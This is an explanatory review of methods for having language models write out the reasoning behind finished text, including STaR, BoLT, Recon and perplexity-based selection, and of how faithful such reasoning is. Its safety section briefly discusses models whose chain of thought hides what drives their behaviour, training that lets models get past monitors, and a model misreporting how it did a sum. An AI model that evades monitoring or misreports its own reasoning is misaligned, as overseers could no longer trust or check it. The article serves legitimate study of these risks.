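# Asking language models to write out the reasoning behind finished text: methods, fidelity and quality problems

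## What is being asked for, and why

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers can give a model a finished passage, such as a proof, a court opinion or a story, and ask it to write out the thinking that led to it. Several groups now do this across large collections of documents and train other models on the resulting reasoning, which may not resemble any thinking that actually took place.

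In April 1953 Watson and Crick (1953), in *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid*, proposed that DNA is a double helix, two chains held together by pairs of chemical units called bases. Near the end of the paper is a sentence that opens "It has not escaped our notice" and goes on to say that the pairing "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism for the genetic material". Here are two thoughts that could have led to it:

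> Adenine bonds only with thymine, and guanine only with cytosine. So the order of bases on one chain fixes the order on the other. If the chains separate, each could serve as the pattern for a new partner. That would explain how genes get copied, so the paper should mention it.

> The paper ought to discuss genetics, but my co-author is afraid the structure is wrong and wants to leave genetics out. If we don't mention the idea, somebody else will write in with it and assume we were too blind to see it. One short sentence will show that we had the idea.

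A careful reader could work out the first thought from the paragraphs before the sentence. The second paraphrases what Crick (1974) recalled in *The double helix* 21 years later, that the sentence was a compromise with Watson and "a claim to priority". The two thoughts are compatible, since Watson and Crick had to see the copying mechanism before they could claim priority for it. The first explains what the sentence says, and the second why they included it and kept it so short. A reader can't tell from the 1953 paper which thought mattered more to them, and Crick's recollection may be inaccurate.

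The *finished text*, y, is a polished passage published without the thinking that produced it. In the example, y is the sentence about copying. The *context*, x, is what came before y. In the example, x consists of the paragraphs on base pairing; elsewhere it is a question or a prompt. The *generated thought*, z, is the reasoning a model writes to account for y. In papers, z is also called a latent thought, a hidden thought, a rationale or a reverse chain of thought.

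### How a model comes to write a thought

During training, a model works through text one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only a piece of a word), assigning a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of ten means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the text was easier to predict.

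Prompting a model means giving it some text, often an instruction, for it to continue. This does not change the model's internal numbers. Intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer is called a *chain of thought*.

A model can write a thought under two conditions. In *forward reasoning*, it sees only the context x, before any answer exists, and draws the thought z from P(z | x), the probability of z given x. In *answer-visible generation*, the prompt also contains the finished text y, and the model draws z from P(z | x, y). For example, a model given only Watson and Crick's paragraphs on base pairing might write a thought about copying, mutation or the quality of the X-ray data. If the prompt also contains their famous sentence about copying, the thought will lead toward copying.

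*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that can see the answer may justify it instead of deriving it. Its Q, A and R correspond to x, y and z here. Reasoning written to justify a conclusion that was already fixed is called *post-hoc rationalisation*. *Anchoring* is the broader term for the dependence of a generated thought on the finished text that the model could see.

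Once the thoughts exist, a second model can learn from them. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, cut mathematical web pages into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk (y), with the three chunks before it as context (x), they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the missing background and reasoning (z). They then used the combined text for *continued pretraining* of a much smaller model, TinyLlama, which means training an existing model further on new text with the same next-word objective. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, trained a model on text that put the thought before the original passage, and compared it with a model trained on the passages alone.

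The thoughts come from P(z | x, y), where the answer y is given, but a model that learns from them will later have to reason from the question x alone. Peng and colleagues argue that the more a thought depends on the answer, the worse it prepares a model to do this.

### Four ways to judge a thought

People who call a generated thought "good" may mean any of four things.

| Property | What it measures | What would test it |
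|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | How much the thought improves a later result, such as a trained model's test score | Comparing results with and without the thought |
| Plausibility | How convincing the thought seems to a reader, whether or not it is true | Asking readers |
| Fidelity to the author | How closely the thought matches what the text's author actually thought while writing | A record of the author's thinking |
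| Faithfulness to the model | How accurately a model's explanation of its own output reports what caused that output | Experiments on the model |

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

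Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a case in which an explanation is useful but wholly unfaithful. A system answers questions and highlights the words in the input that supposedly mattered. When its answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so they do better at their task even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

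In one version of their training, Ruan and colleagues separated the thoughts from the passages they explained and mixed them with unrelated chunks of text. This largely prevented the model from using a thought to learn why a particular passage reads as it does. The trained model still solved 22.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 25.4% when thoughts and passages were paired and 5.7% for a model that had reread the raw text many times. Most of the benefit on that test therefore came from reading worked reasoning of any sort. The pairing mattered more on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where separating thoughts from passages removed about half the gain.

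Written-out reasoning can also be faithful without being useful. If Crick remembered correctly, the thought about priority is closer to why the sentence was written than the thought about base pairing is. But a model meant to learn biology would learn very little from the thought about priority.

### Two reasons to want the reasoning

One reason is that published text leaves out what a learner most needs. Crick wrote that the structure of DNA appears in his and Watson's paper "like a rabbit out of a hat", with no sign of how they arrived at it. Ishibashi and colleagues note that proofs likewise omit the failed attempts and the search for counterexamples, and that legal opinions omit the precedents a judge recalled and weighed. Ruan and colleagues describe web text as the compressed outcome of a longer thought process, and suspect that this compression partly explains why models need so much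 more text than people do. They also expect the supply of text to become a bottleneck, because the computing power available for training grows much faster than the web.

Other ways of teaching models to reason depend on a reward for getting the answer right. This mostly confines them to fields such as mathematics and programming, because a machine can't mark a legal opinion correct in the same way. Finished text exists in every field, so writing out the reasoning behind it can be done on a large scale. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that added a plan to each of 1.8 million scientific papers and deliberation before each section, which roughly doubled the amount of text.

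For this purpose, the reasoning does not have to be the author's. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) prompts the model for the thoughts of an expert analysing a document, so the output represents a reader's thinking and need not match the writer's.

The other reason is safety. A model that learns from text in which readable reasoning comes before the conclusion may come to reason that way itself, and people could then check its reasoning. The Visible Thoughts Project, announced in 2021, pursued a similar hope with thoughts written by people. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automated monitor can read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave, so that people can block or review the action.

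Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect those signs to appear. On hard tasks, a model may have to write out some of its reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, and in a transformer a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written words at some point, because they serve as the model's working memory. On easier tasks, a model may simply tend to write its reasoning down, and training can weaken that tendency.

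The working-memory argument applies to forward reasoning, but not to thoughts a model writes about a text it can already see. When a model explains Watson and Crick's sentence, the sentence is already in the prompt, so it would be the same even if the model's explanation were nonsense.

Truthfulness matters far more when reasoning is used to check a model than when it is used as training data. Students can learn from a tidy derivation that no mathematician ever followed, and their exam results show whether it worked. A monitor has no such test and acts on the content of the reasoning, so if the reasoning describes a harmless plan while something else drives the model's behaviour, the monitor will wrongly reassure people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached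 it. They suggest that this may be the worst case, presumably worse than an explanation nobody believes.

The written reasoning needs to be faithful to the model, meaning that it drives the model's answers. Matching a human author's reasoning is neither necessary nor enough for this. People can inspect a model whose reasoning drives its answers even if no living mathematician reasons that way. And even if the training data reconstructed Crick's thoughts perfectly, the trained model's own reasoning might not drive its answers.

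Checking does not require the whole truth either. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought leave things out and still think them worth monitoring. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) specify that the reasoning must stay coupled to what the model does and must contain the information a monitor needs. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it shapes the reasoning to earn a high reward, not to inform a monitor that later reads it. Training a model to reason briefly, or to get past a monitor, can remove the information the monitor needs.

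Thoughts written with the answer in view may bring a further risk. Peng and colleagues argue that models trained on rationalisations pick up a confident, linear style that suits someone who already knows the answer. They are concerned with test performance on unfamiliar problems. Such a model may also be harder to check, because it has learned from justifications to write more of them, but this is a guess about faithfulness that their measurements of answer dependence do not settle.

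### Another writer's text and one's own output

A model can also be asked to explain something it wrote itself. The request looks much the same, but the causes are in a different place. The causes of Watson and Crick's sentence were in two people's heads, and a model has to infer them from x, y and a broad knowledge of how people think and write, roughly as a historian would. (It may also have read Crick's 1974 article, in which case a correct answer about priority would be recall rather than reconstruction.) The causes of a model's own output are computations inside that model, and it might have some access to them that outsiders lack.

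Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for such privileged access in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what internal features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, while an unrelated model of similar size scored 70 and a related model with nearly nine times as many parameters scored at most 74. However, close variants of Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the copy, so the advantage may come from having similar internals.

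*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations by how well they help an observer predict a model's answers to slightly altered questions. Models' own explanations had a small but consistent advantage over those that other models wrote for the same answers, of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on the paper's measure of predictive gain.

Other tests find no privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a result that models predict their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, no better than they predict other models'. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. This dispute doesn't affect the case of Crick, because no model contains his inner states.

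Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at the other. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren learn to do. That would be an excellent guess about how a person did the sum, but it is false as a report on the model. In the terms of *State over Tokens* (2025), the explanation gives *a* valid path to the answer, not *the* path the model took. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide.

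The two tasks also have to be tested differently. Mayne and colleagues can change a patient's age in a medical question, run the model again and see whether its answer changes as its explanation implied. Researchers can't rerun a human writer's past in this way, for example by giving Crick a less nervous co-author in 1953, so their evidence has to come from whatever record of the writer's thinking survives.

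## How a model is prompted to write the thought

The practice goes back to exam-style questions with short answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to learn from its own reasoning. They had many questions with known answers, but only a handful with worked reasoning. They prompted GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, with about ten of the worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each new question. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, trained a fresh copy of GPT-J on them, and used that copy to write the next round of rationales.

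The model learned nothing from the questions it failed, so it eventually stopped improving. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the answer as a hint. In one of their examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the choice "grocery cart" is marked "CORRECT". The rationale is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a cart fits best. For an addition problem, the hint was the correct sum. The model still had to write its own rationale and finish with an answer. If the answer was right, they removed the hint and added the rationale to the training data, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

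They called this step rationalisation. In the notation used here, the model normally draws a thought from P(z | x), but with the hint it draws from P(z | x, y), which they suggest "may be a better search space". For example, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right when given only worked examples, so a hundred attempts would produce about one usable rationale. With hints, one round of training raised its accuracy to 32%. The step helped less on commonsense questions and hardly at all on school mathematics. By the end of the commonsense run, the model was producing usable rationales for 78.2% of the training questions unaided and for another 8.5% with the hint. On the remaining 13% or so, it failed to end on the right answer even when the prompt marked it.

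A paragraph of finished text is a much harder target than "grocery cart". Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Recon*, point out that when the output is free-form language, researchers can't just generate reasoning from the context and wait for an attempt that produces the right text. There are too many other things the model could write. So the hint, which Zelikman and colleagues kept for failed questions, becomes the normal procedure, and the model sees the finished text every time. Researchers also lose an easy check. A rationale that ends in "fruit basket" is wrong and can go in the bin, but a thought about a court opinion doesn't end in anything a program can mark. (Some groups now generate several thoughts and score them, which partly makes up for this.)

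Zelikman and colleagues noted that the hint for a given question and answer can be phrased in more than one way, and they left other kinds of hint to future work. Later researchers have phrased the request for reasoning in very different ways.

### Asking for what the text leaves out

Ruan and colleagues split mathematical web pages at sentence boundaries into chunks of random length, from one sentence to twenty. They show GPT-4o-mini only the chunk it has to explain (the "suffix" in the prompt) and the three chunks before it (the "prefix").

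The prompt asks for the latent thoughts "underlying the creation of the suffix", including missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim, especially step-by-step derivations. The model should concentrate on what the suffix leaves unstated and not repeat the prefix. It should write short declarative sentences, avoid vague phrases, and make every word informative. It also has to avoid the terms "prefix" and "suffix", because its output goes straight into a computer program.

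One of the web pages explains principal component analysis, a way of summarising data by finding the directions in which it varies most. The page says readers must shift the data so that its average is zero, or they can't find the best summary. The thought adds the reason, which is that if the data is off-centre, the calculated variance will reflect where the average lies rather than how the points spread out. The next chunk describes looking for the line with the largest sum of squared distances, and the thought for that chunk introduces the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors, the standard tools for finding the line.

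These thoughts resemble a textbook's explanatory notes. The prompt's opening words are about how the text came to be written, but any expert reader could supply the contents it lists. A model following the prompt would explain why base pairing suggests a copying mechanism. It would have no reason to mention that Crick was worried about priority, because a motive is neither background knowledge nor a step in a derivation.

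On average, GPT-4o-mini wrote 2.3 tokens of thought for every token of the original.

### Asking for an inner monologue

Ishibashi and colleagues thought that Ruan's group had mainly added background knowledge, and they wanted to recreate the thinking of the person who wrote the text. Their prompt tells the model to emulate "the internal thought process of an expert preparing to write a technical text". It gives six steps:

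1. State the goal, starting with "OK".
2. Recall the relevant formulas, definitions or theorems.
3. Consider two or three approaches.
4. Work through each of them briefly.
5. Choose one and develop it in detail.
6. Check the result.

The prompt also supplies phrases for the expert to use, such as "Wait, what was that formula again?" and "Hmm, that doesn't quite work because...".

Before writing the monologue, the model has to fill in an analysis to base it on. It states the goal of the text, lists what the author probably knew but left out, names one or two possible approaches, and explains why the approach in the text is the most appropriate. In the fifth step, the model also has to choose the method that "best aligns with the given text". So before the expert in the monologue starts comparing approaches, the model has already written down which one the expert will choose. In the prompt's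 worked example, on the binomial theorem, the expert tries a proof by induction, finds it messy, and settles on counting combinations. That choice was fixed in advance, because the accompanying text uses the language of combinations.

Ishibashi and colleagues say the resulting thoughts have four characteristics: a human-like style, recall of background knowledge, decisions, and self-checking. One of their examples concerns an algebra lemma whose entire published proof is a remark that the result is immediate from the definitions. In the generated thought, the expert recalls the definitions, works through both parts of the lemma, checks whether the second part follows, and decides to mark the proof as trivial.

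The thoughts here came from Gemma2-9B-it, a small open model. Its input was a passage of at most 512 tokens, with no separate context. Each thought was also limited to 512 tokens and was resampled if it ran over. The same prompt was used for scientific web pages and American court opinions, although its instructions mention technical writing and its only worked example is mathematical.

### One paragraph, two prompts

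Suppose a council has told residents that in October divers found a crack in the north pier of a bridge, below the waterline. Its notice continues:

> Lorries may not use the bridge until further notice. Cars may cross one at a time. Our engineers will inspect the pier again in August, when the river is low.

The two thoughts below are illustrations and not output from either study. The first follows the instructions of Ruan and colleagues:

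> A cracked pier may not support the weight it was built for. A loaded lorry can weigh 40 tonnes. A car weighs about 1.5 tonnes, but a line of cars can weigh as much as a lorry, so letting cars cross one at a time keeps the load small. The crack is under water, and river levels are often lowest in late summer, so the pier will be easier to inspect in August.

The second follows those of Ishibashi and colleagues:

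> Let's tell people who can use the bridge. We could close it completely. Hmm, that's the safest option, but then the people on the far side have a 20-mile drive to the hospital. What about a weight limit? No, most drivers don't know what their car weighs. Wait, everybody knows whether they're driving a lorry, so we ban lorries. Ten cars nose to tail would still weigh 15 tonnes, so we let cars cross one at a time. We'll look at the pier again in August, when the river is low.

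A reader could check most of the first thought in a reference book. The second contains a hospital, a 20-mile drive and two rejected plans, none of which appear in the notice. The prompt requires alternatives and the notice mentions none, so the model has to invent them. The council may have considered closing the bridge, or its insurer may have dictated the whole notice. The second thought sounds much more like a person thinking, but it makes more claims about the author that could be false.

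The model writes "Hmm" and "Wait" because its prompt includes an instruction to use phrases like these, so they aren't evidence that anyone at the council hesitated.

### Keeping the finished text out of the thought

Both illustrations reveal what the notice says. Ishibashi and colleagues don't forbid this, and Ruan and colleagues only discourage it indirectly, by asking for what the text leaves unstated. But a model trained on such thoughts will later have to reason without the finished text, and it may learn to refer to an answer it hasn't written yet.

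Zhu and colleagues publish a prompt that addresses this directly. They try to predict what a particular Supreme Court justice, British prime minister, podcast host or Reddit user will say next in a conversation. Here x is the conversation so far and y is the person's next remark. They call this way of prompting Backward Synthesis and use it as the baseline for their own method, which adds a way of choosing among thoughts.

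The prompt tells the model to write as the speaker, for example as a Supreme Court justice reconstructing their own thoughts during an oral argument. It labels the speaker's earlier turns "I" instead of using a name, which Zhu and colleagues say reduces bias from the name. A model that saw "Antonin Scalia" might lean on what it had read about him.

The model must then write in the first person and the present tense, as if it were reading the conversation for the first time. It should give its immediate reactions, bring in beliefs and values where they matter, and arrive naturally at what to say, why, and how. The thought has to read "as if the response has not been written yet", so it must never quote or allude to the actual response.

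These instructions conflict, since a thought that works out what to say more or less alludes to it. The prompt seems to distinguish an intention from the words that carry it out. For the bridge, "I want to keep heavy loads off that pier without cutting anyone off" would probably be acceptable, while "I'll say that lorries may not use the bridge" would not. The prompt gives no guidance on thoughts in between, such as "lorries are the problem". Even when a model follows these instructions, it has already seen the response, and Zhu and colleagues still call the results rationalisations.

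A more recent prompt, described in *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026), lets the answer appear, but only in the last block of text. It is used to create training data for models that reason with pictures, with a written thought between one image and the next. The model that writes the thoughts sees the question, the correct answer, a suggested approach and all the images.

The model also has to write as though it were producing the intermediate images, such as a depth map or a bird's-eye view, although they all existed before it started. In the first block it looks at the original images, says which view it will make next and explains why. In each later block it describes what the new view shows and then either plans another or concludes. If any block is missing, the pipeline rejects the output and runs the model again.

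### How much text one thought explains

In 2024, Xu, Shen and colleagues used a method called Thoughts of Words, which inserts thoughts that explain why a particular word comes next. For the bridge notice, one thought might explain why "August" follows "again in". This ties each thought to a specific word, but many words need no explanation, and a thought about one word can't explain much about why a paragraph is structured as it is.

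*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a chunk of text and tells it to insert thoughts wherever the meaning calls for them. A dense derivation could get a thought after every line, and a plain description only one or two. The model returns y₁, z₁, y₂, z₂ and so on, where the y's are pieces of the original text and the z's are thoughts. Joining the y's gives back the original chunk. The whole chunk is in the prompt, so the model has access to y₂ when it writes z₁.

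*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* uses whole documents, truncated at 2,000 tokens. Its prompt has three sentences. The first is a request for an expert's thought process while analysing the text, with a focus on "complex and informative aspects". The second is an instruction to skip trivial details, and the third is a recommendation to use the Feynman technique, which means explaining something in simple terms to make sure you understand it. Because the expert is a reader, there is no need to hide the text from the model or have it guess what the author was thinking.

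The models that wrote these thoughts already reasoned at length before replying. The researchers kept up to 8,000 tokens of this reasoning and stopped before the reply, which they found was often just a summary. One of their documents is a single sentence stating that 890 is the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. The thought for it is 1,054 tokens long. In it, the model divides n³ + 100 by n + 10 and gets a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900. The largest divisor of 900 is 900 itself, so n is 890. The model then checks the result and looks for a larger n.

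When the length of the thoughts isn't fixed, it varies with the material. Mathematics and physics documents received some of the longest thoughts. Thoughts for documents classed as needing advanced reasoning had about 50% more tokens than thoughts for documents classed as needing none. But texts for experts received shorter thoughts than texts for undergraduates. The researchers suggest that expert texts may use more specialised concepts without needing more reasoning steps.

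A single thought can cover only part of a long document, and the model may keep choosing the same sort of thing. To get more variety, the researchers tried inserting a marker at a random point in the document and telling the model that the expert was focused there. This made little difference to the trained models, so they kept the simpler prompt.

### Where the thought goes

The table compares the six designs whose instructions are described above.

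| Design | What the model sees | What it has to include | What it has to leave out | Where the thought goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | A question with the right answer marked | A rationale like those in the worked examples | Nothing, but the researchers delete the hint afterwards | Between question and answer |
| Ruan and colleagues | A chunk and the three before it | Missing background and the reasoning behind each claim | Repetition of earlier text; the words "prefix" and "suffix" | Before or after the chunk, at random |
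| Ishibashi and colleagues | A passage of up to 512 tokens | A goal, recalled knowledge, alternatives, a choice and a check | Nothing | Before the passage |
| Zhu and colleagues | A conversation and the next remark | Reactions, beliefs and an intention | Any quotation of the remark or allusion to it | Between conversation and remark |
| *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* | A document of up to 2,000 tokens | An expert reader's analysis | Trivial details | After the document |
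| *ThinkMorph-SSL* | A question, its answer and all the images | What each view shows and what to do next | The answer, until the last block | Between the images |

Placement matters because a language model predicts text from left to right, so a thought can only help with the words that come after it. When the thought comes before the finished text, the model in training learns to predict the text with the help of the thought. It also learns to produce the thought without seeing the text, although the model that originally wrote the thought, such as GPT-4o-mini, could see the text. Zelikman and colleagues achieved the same effect by deleting the hint.

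A thought placed after the text can't make that text easier to predict. In the example about 890, the model in training first has to predict the number without any working. The thought then goes through the remainder and the divisors and arrives at 890 again. This second 890 is much easier to predict because it follows the steps that lead to it, and the model learns from it how to reach the answer.

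Ruan and colleagues place each thought before or after its chunk at random, with equal probability. Special markers open and close the thought, and another marker shows its position. Thoughts placed before the chunk teach the model to think and then write, while those placed after it teach the model to work out the thinking behind a text, which is the job GPT-4o-mini was doing. Ruan and colleagues later use the trained model to write thoughts for new documents. At test time, if someone gives the model a question followed by the opening marker, it starts to reason as it learned to before a chunk.

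Zhu and colleagues mostly use the thoughts as examples in the prompt rather than as training data. To predict a new remark, their system looks up eight similar moments from the same person's past and puts them in the prompt, each with its conversation, its thought and the remark that followed. They tell the model to study how the thoughts lead to the remarks and do the same for the new conversation.

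None of the prompts in the table includes a record of anyone's thinking. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* also tested a method that made some use of recorded reasoning. It took a dataset in which a model had reasoned its way to each response, and trained a second model to reconstruct the reasoning from the question and response. The second model was then given ordinary documents in place of responses. Models trained on the thoughts it generated did slightly better on most tests, but the paper considers the gain too small to justify the extra work. The recorded reasoning came from a language model, so even this method had no examples of how a person thinks while writing.

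## Choosing the thought that best predicts the text

A model prompted four times for the thinking behind the same text will usually write four different thoughts. No program can mark these right or wrong, but researchers can use the text itself to compare them. If a thought leads to the text, a model should predict the text better with that thought in its prompt than without it. So researchers can generate several thoughts, test how well each one predicts the text, and keep the best.

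This method works for any kind of writing, but it tests only how well a thought predicts the text. A thought may do that very well without resembling anything the author thought.

### Rewriting a thought piece by piece

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, wanted to train a model to plan before writing stories, essays and business documents. They collected requests (x) and good responses to them (y), and searched for the thought z that gives the response the lowest perplexity:

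z* = argmin PPL(y | x, z)

Here "argmin" means whichever z makes the perplexity smallest. Nobody can try every possible thought, so the search starts from a complete draft and improves it in places:

1. A model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) sees the request and the response and writes a first thought, which the researchers treat as a series of segments.
2. The model rewrites one segment, with the request, the response and the rest of the thought in view. This produces one or more candidates.
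3. The researchers put each candidate into the full thought and measure the perplexity of the response given the request and that thought. They keep the candidate with the lowest perplexity. The old segment also competes, so the perplexity can never rise.
4. They move on to another segment, and stop when the perplexity reaches a target or the search reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The *loss* for a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. If the average loss on a response is 2.3 nats per token with the first draft of a thought, the perplexity is e^2.3, or about 10.0. If rewriting one segment of the thought lowers the average loss to 2.1 nats, the perplexity falls to e^2.1, or about 8.2. On average, the model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing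 among about eight equally likely tokens, down from ten.

That small improvement per token adds up. Over a 500-token response, the total loss falls by 100 nats, which makes the whole response e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, times more probable.

For the bridge notice, a first draft of the reasoning might include "People need to know about the traffic arrangements", and a rewrite might replace this with "Weight is the problem, so the heavy vehicles have to go, but we needn't stop everyone". The search would keep the rewrite because it makes both "Lorries may not use the bridge" and "Cars may cross" less surprising.

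In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues give the limit as ten steps and the target perplexity as 0.25. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, the value for perfect prediction, so the target is probably an average loss of 0.25 nats. That is a perplexity of about 1.3, and the model would typically have to give each correct token a probability of nearly 80%. To achieve this for a human-written story, a thought would probably have to give away much of it.

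The search lowered the perplexity for the vast majority of responses. It also tended to make the thoughts longer, which Wang and colleagues interpret as more detailed reasoning, though a longer thought also has more room for details taken from the response. They then discarded thoughts that kept repeating the same phrases and thoughts that still contained "hmm" and "wait" in their last tenth. This left 20,000 thoughts, and a model trained on them wrote better than one trained on the first drafts of the thoughts.

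### Weighing four thoughts against each other

The perplexity search does not account for how likely anyone was to have the thought, so it will choose a bizarre thought over a sensible one that predicts the text slightly less well. Ruan and colleagues' method, BoLT (Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts), accounts for this likelihood.

They had found that GPT-4o-mini's thoughts made good training data, but a model trained on them may never get much better than GPT-4o-mini. So they wanted the small model, TinyLlama, to write its own thoughts. It had already trained on thoughts placed both before and after their chunks of text, so it could assign a probability to a thought with or without the text in its context.

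For each chunk, the model draws four thoughts with the text visible. The researchers give each thought a weight:

w = p(z, y | x) / q(z | x, y) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / q(z | x, y)

The first factor, p(z | x), is the *prior*, the probability of the thought before the model has seen the text. Far-fetched and needlessly complicated thoughts have a low prior. The second factor, p(y | x, z), is the *likelihood*, the probability of the text given the thought. It carries the same information as the perplexity in the previous method.

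The divisor, q(z | x, y), is the probability that the model writes thought z when it can see the text. Ruan and colleagues describe dividing by q as penalizing thoughts that are "too obvious". The division also corrects for how the thoughts were collected. A thought with a high q is likely to turn up often among the four, and without the division, both its frequency and its weight would raise its chance of being chosen.

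In a made-up example, thought A about the bridge is "The pier is cracked, so we have to restrict traffic". Thought B is "What matters is the total load on the pier, so lorries are out, but a single car is fine".

| | Prior | Likelihood | q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.02 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.005 |
| Thought B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 × 0.30 / 0.10 = 0.03 |

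A was the likelier thought beforehand, but B predicts the notice three times as well, and the model writes A four times as readily once it has seen the notice. The final choice is a random draw in which each thought's chance is proportional to its weight. If the pool holds one A and one B, the draw picks B with probability 0.03 / 0.035, or 6/7. If it holds three As and one B, the probability of B drops to 2/3. (Real thoughts are much longer, so their probabilities are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.)

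The selected thoughts then become training data, and the process repeats:

1. Train TinyLlama on a small set of mathematical web pages, 240 million tokens, with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini.
2. Have the trained model write four thoughts for every chunk of a larger set, 1.92 billion tokens, and select one by weight.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original TinyLlama on the larger set with the selected thoughts.
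4. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

Each round starts from the same original model and uses the same web pages, so any improvement between rounds has to come from the thoughts. Ruan and colleagues show a case in which a later model corrected a mistake in an earlier model's thoughts. In a second version of the experiment, closer to how a company might use the method, they kept training the same model and gave it new web pages each round.

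They expected the improvement to come from selecting thoughts, not merely from training the model on its own output, because the selected thoughts are better on average than those the model writes. As the number of samples grows, the selected thoughts are mathematically guaranteed to approach draws from the model's *posterior*, p(z | x, y). This is the probability of a thought given the text, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the thought's prior times its likelihood. The trained models kept improving as the number of samples went from one to two, four and eight.

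In the bridge example, a very large pool would hold about four As for every B. Four As have a total weight of 0.02 and one B has 0.03, so the draw would pick three Bs for every two As. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the same odds, 0.003 to 0.002. The 6/7 is therefore partly due to the small pool, and more samples would bring it closer to 3/5.

### Hiding the response and writing it again

BoLT and the perplexity search score a thought by the probability of the text's exact words. Recon, Zhu and colleagues' method, uses the thought to write a new text and compares that text with the original.

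They explain the idea with someone who orders orange juice in a café. The thought "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order, but a thirsty person would more naturally ask for water. "I like orange juice" is better because it accounts for the particular drink. You could guess the order from that thought alone, but probably not from the first.

The text here is a person's next remark in a conversation, for example a Supreme Court justice's or a prime minister's. A model sees the conversation and the real remark and writes four thoughts that might have led to the remark. For each thought, a model then sees the conversation and the thought, but not the real remark, and writes what the person might have said. A judge, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compares the four new remarks with the real one and scores each from 0 to 1 on style, intent and values, with lower scores for remarks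 that add things the real one doesn't support. The thought that led to the best match is kept. This takes nine model calls for each remark, compared with one call to write a single thought.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the selected thoughts help predict unseen remarks. They ran the prediction system described earlier with Recon's selected thoughts attached to its examples from the person's past. They then replaced those thoughts with ones from a single pass of the same prompt and kept everything else the same. A judge decided which prediction was closer to what the person actually said. The researchers left out ties, so a 50% win rate would mean that selecting thoughts made no difference.

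| Thoughts compared with single-pass thoughts | Model making the predictions | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by Recon | Qwen3-8B | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 54.7% |
| Selected by Recon | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.1% |
| Selected by Recon | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 53.5% |
| Selected by Recon | GPT-5-mini | Two people, 100 pairs | 60.7% |
| By a model trained only to reproduce the response | Qwen3-8B | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 38.4% |

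A win rate of 54.7% is about eleven wins for every nine losses. But Gemini both selected the thoughts and judged the predictions, so the thoughts may have suited this judge. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judged the same predictions, the advantage shrank by more than half. Most of the remaining advantage came from the Supreme Court, where the win rate was 55.5%, compared with 49.7% for the prime ministers.

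The human raters were more favourable, but they saw at most 100 pairs, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. They also agreed with each other only 68% of the time. Together, the results suggest that selection helps a little, and helps some speakers more than others.

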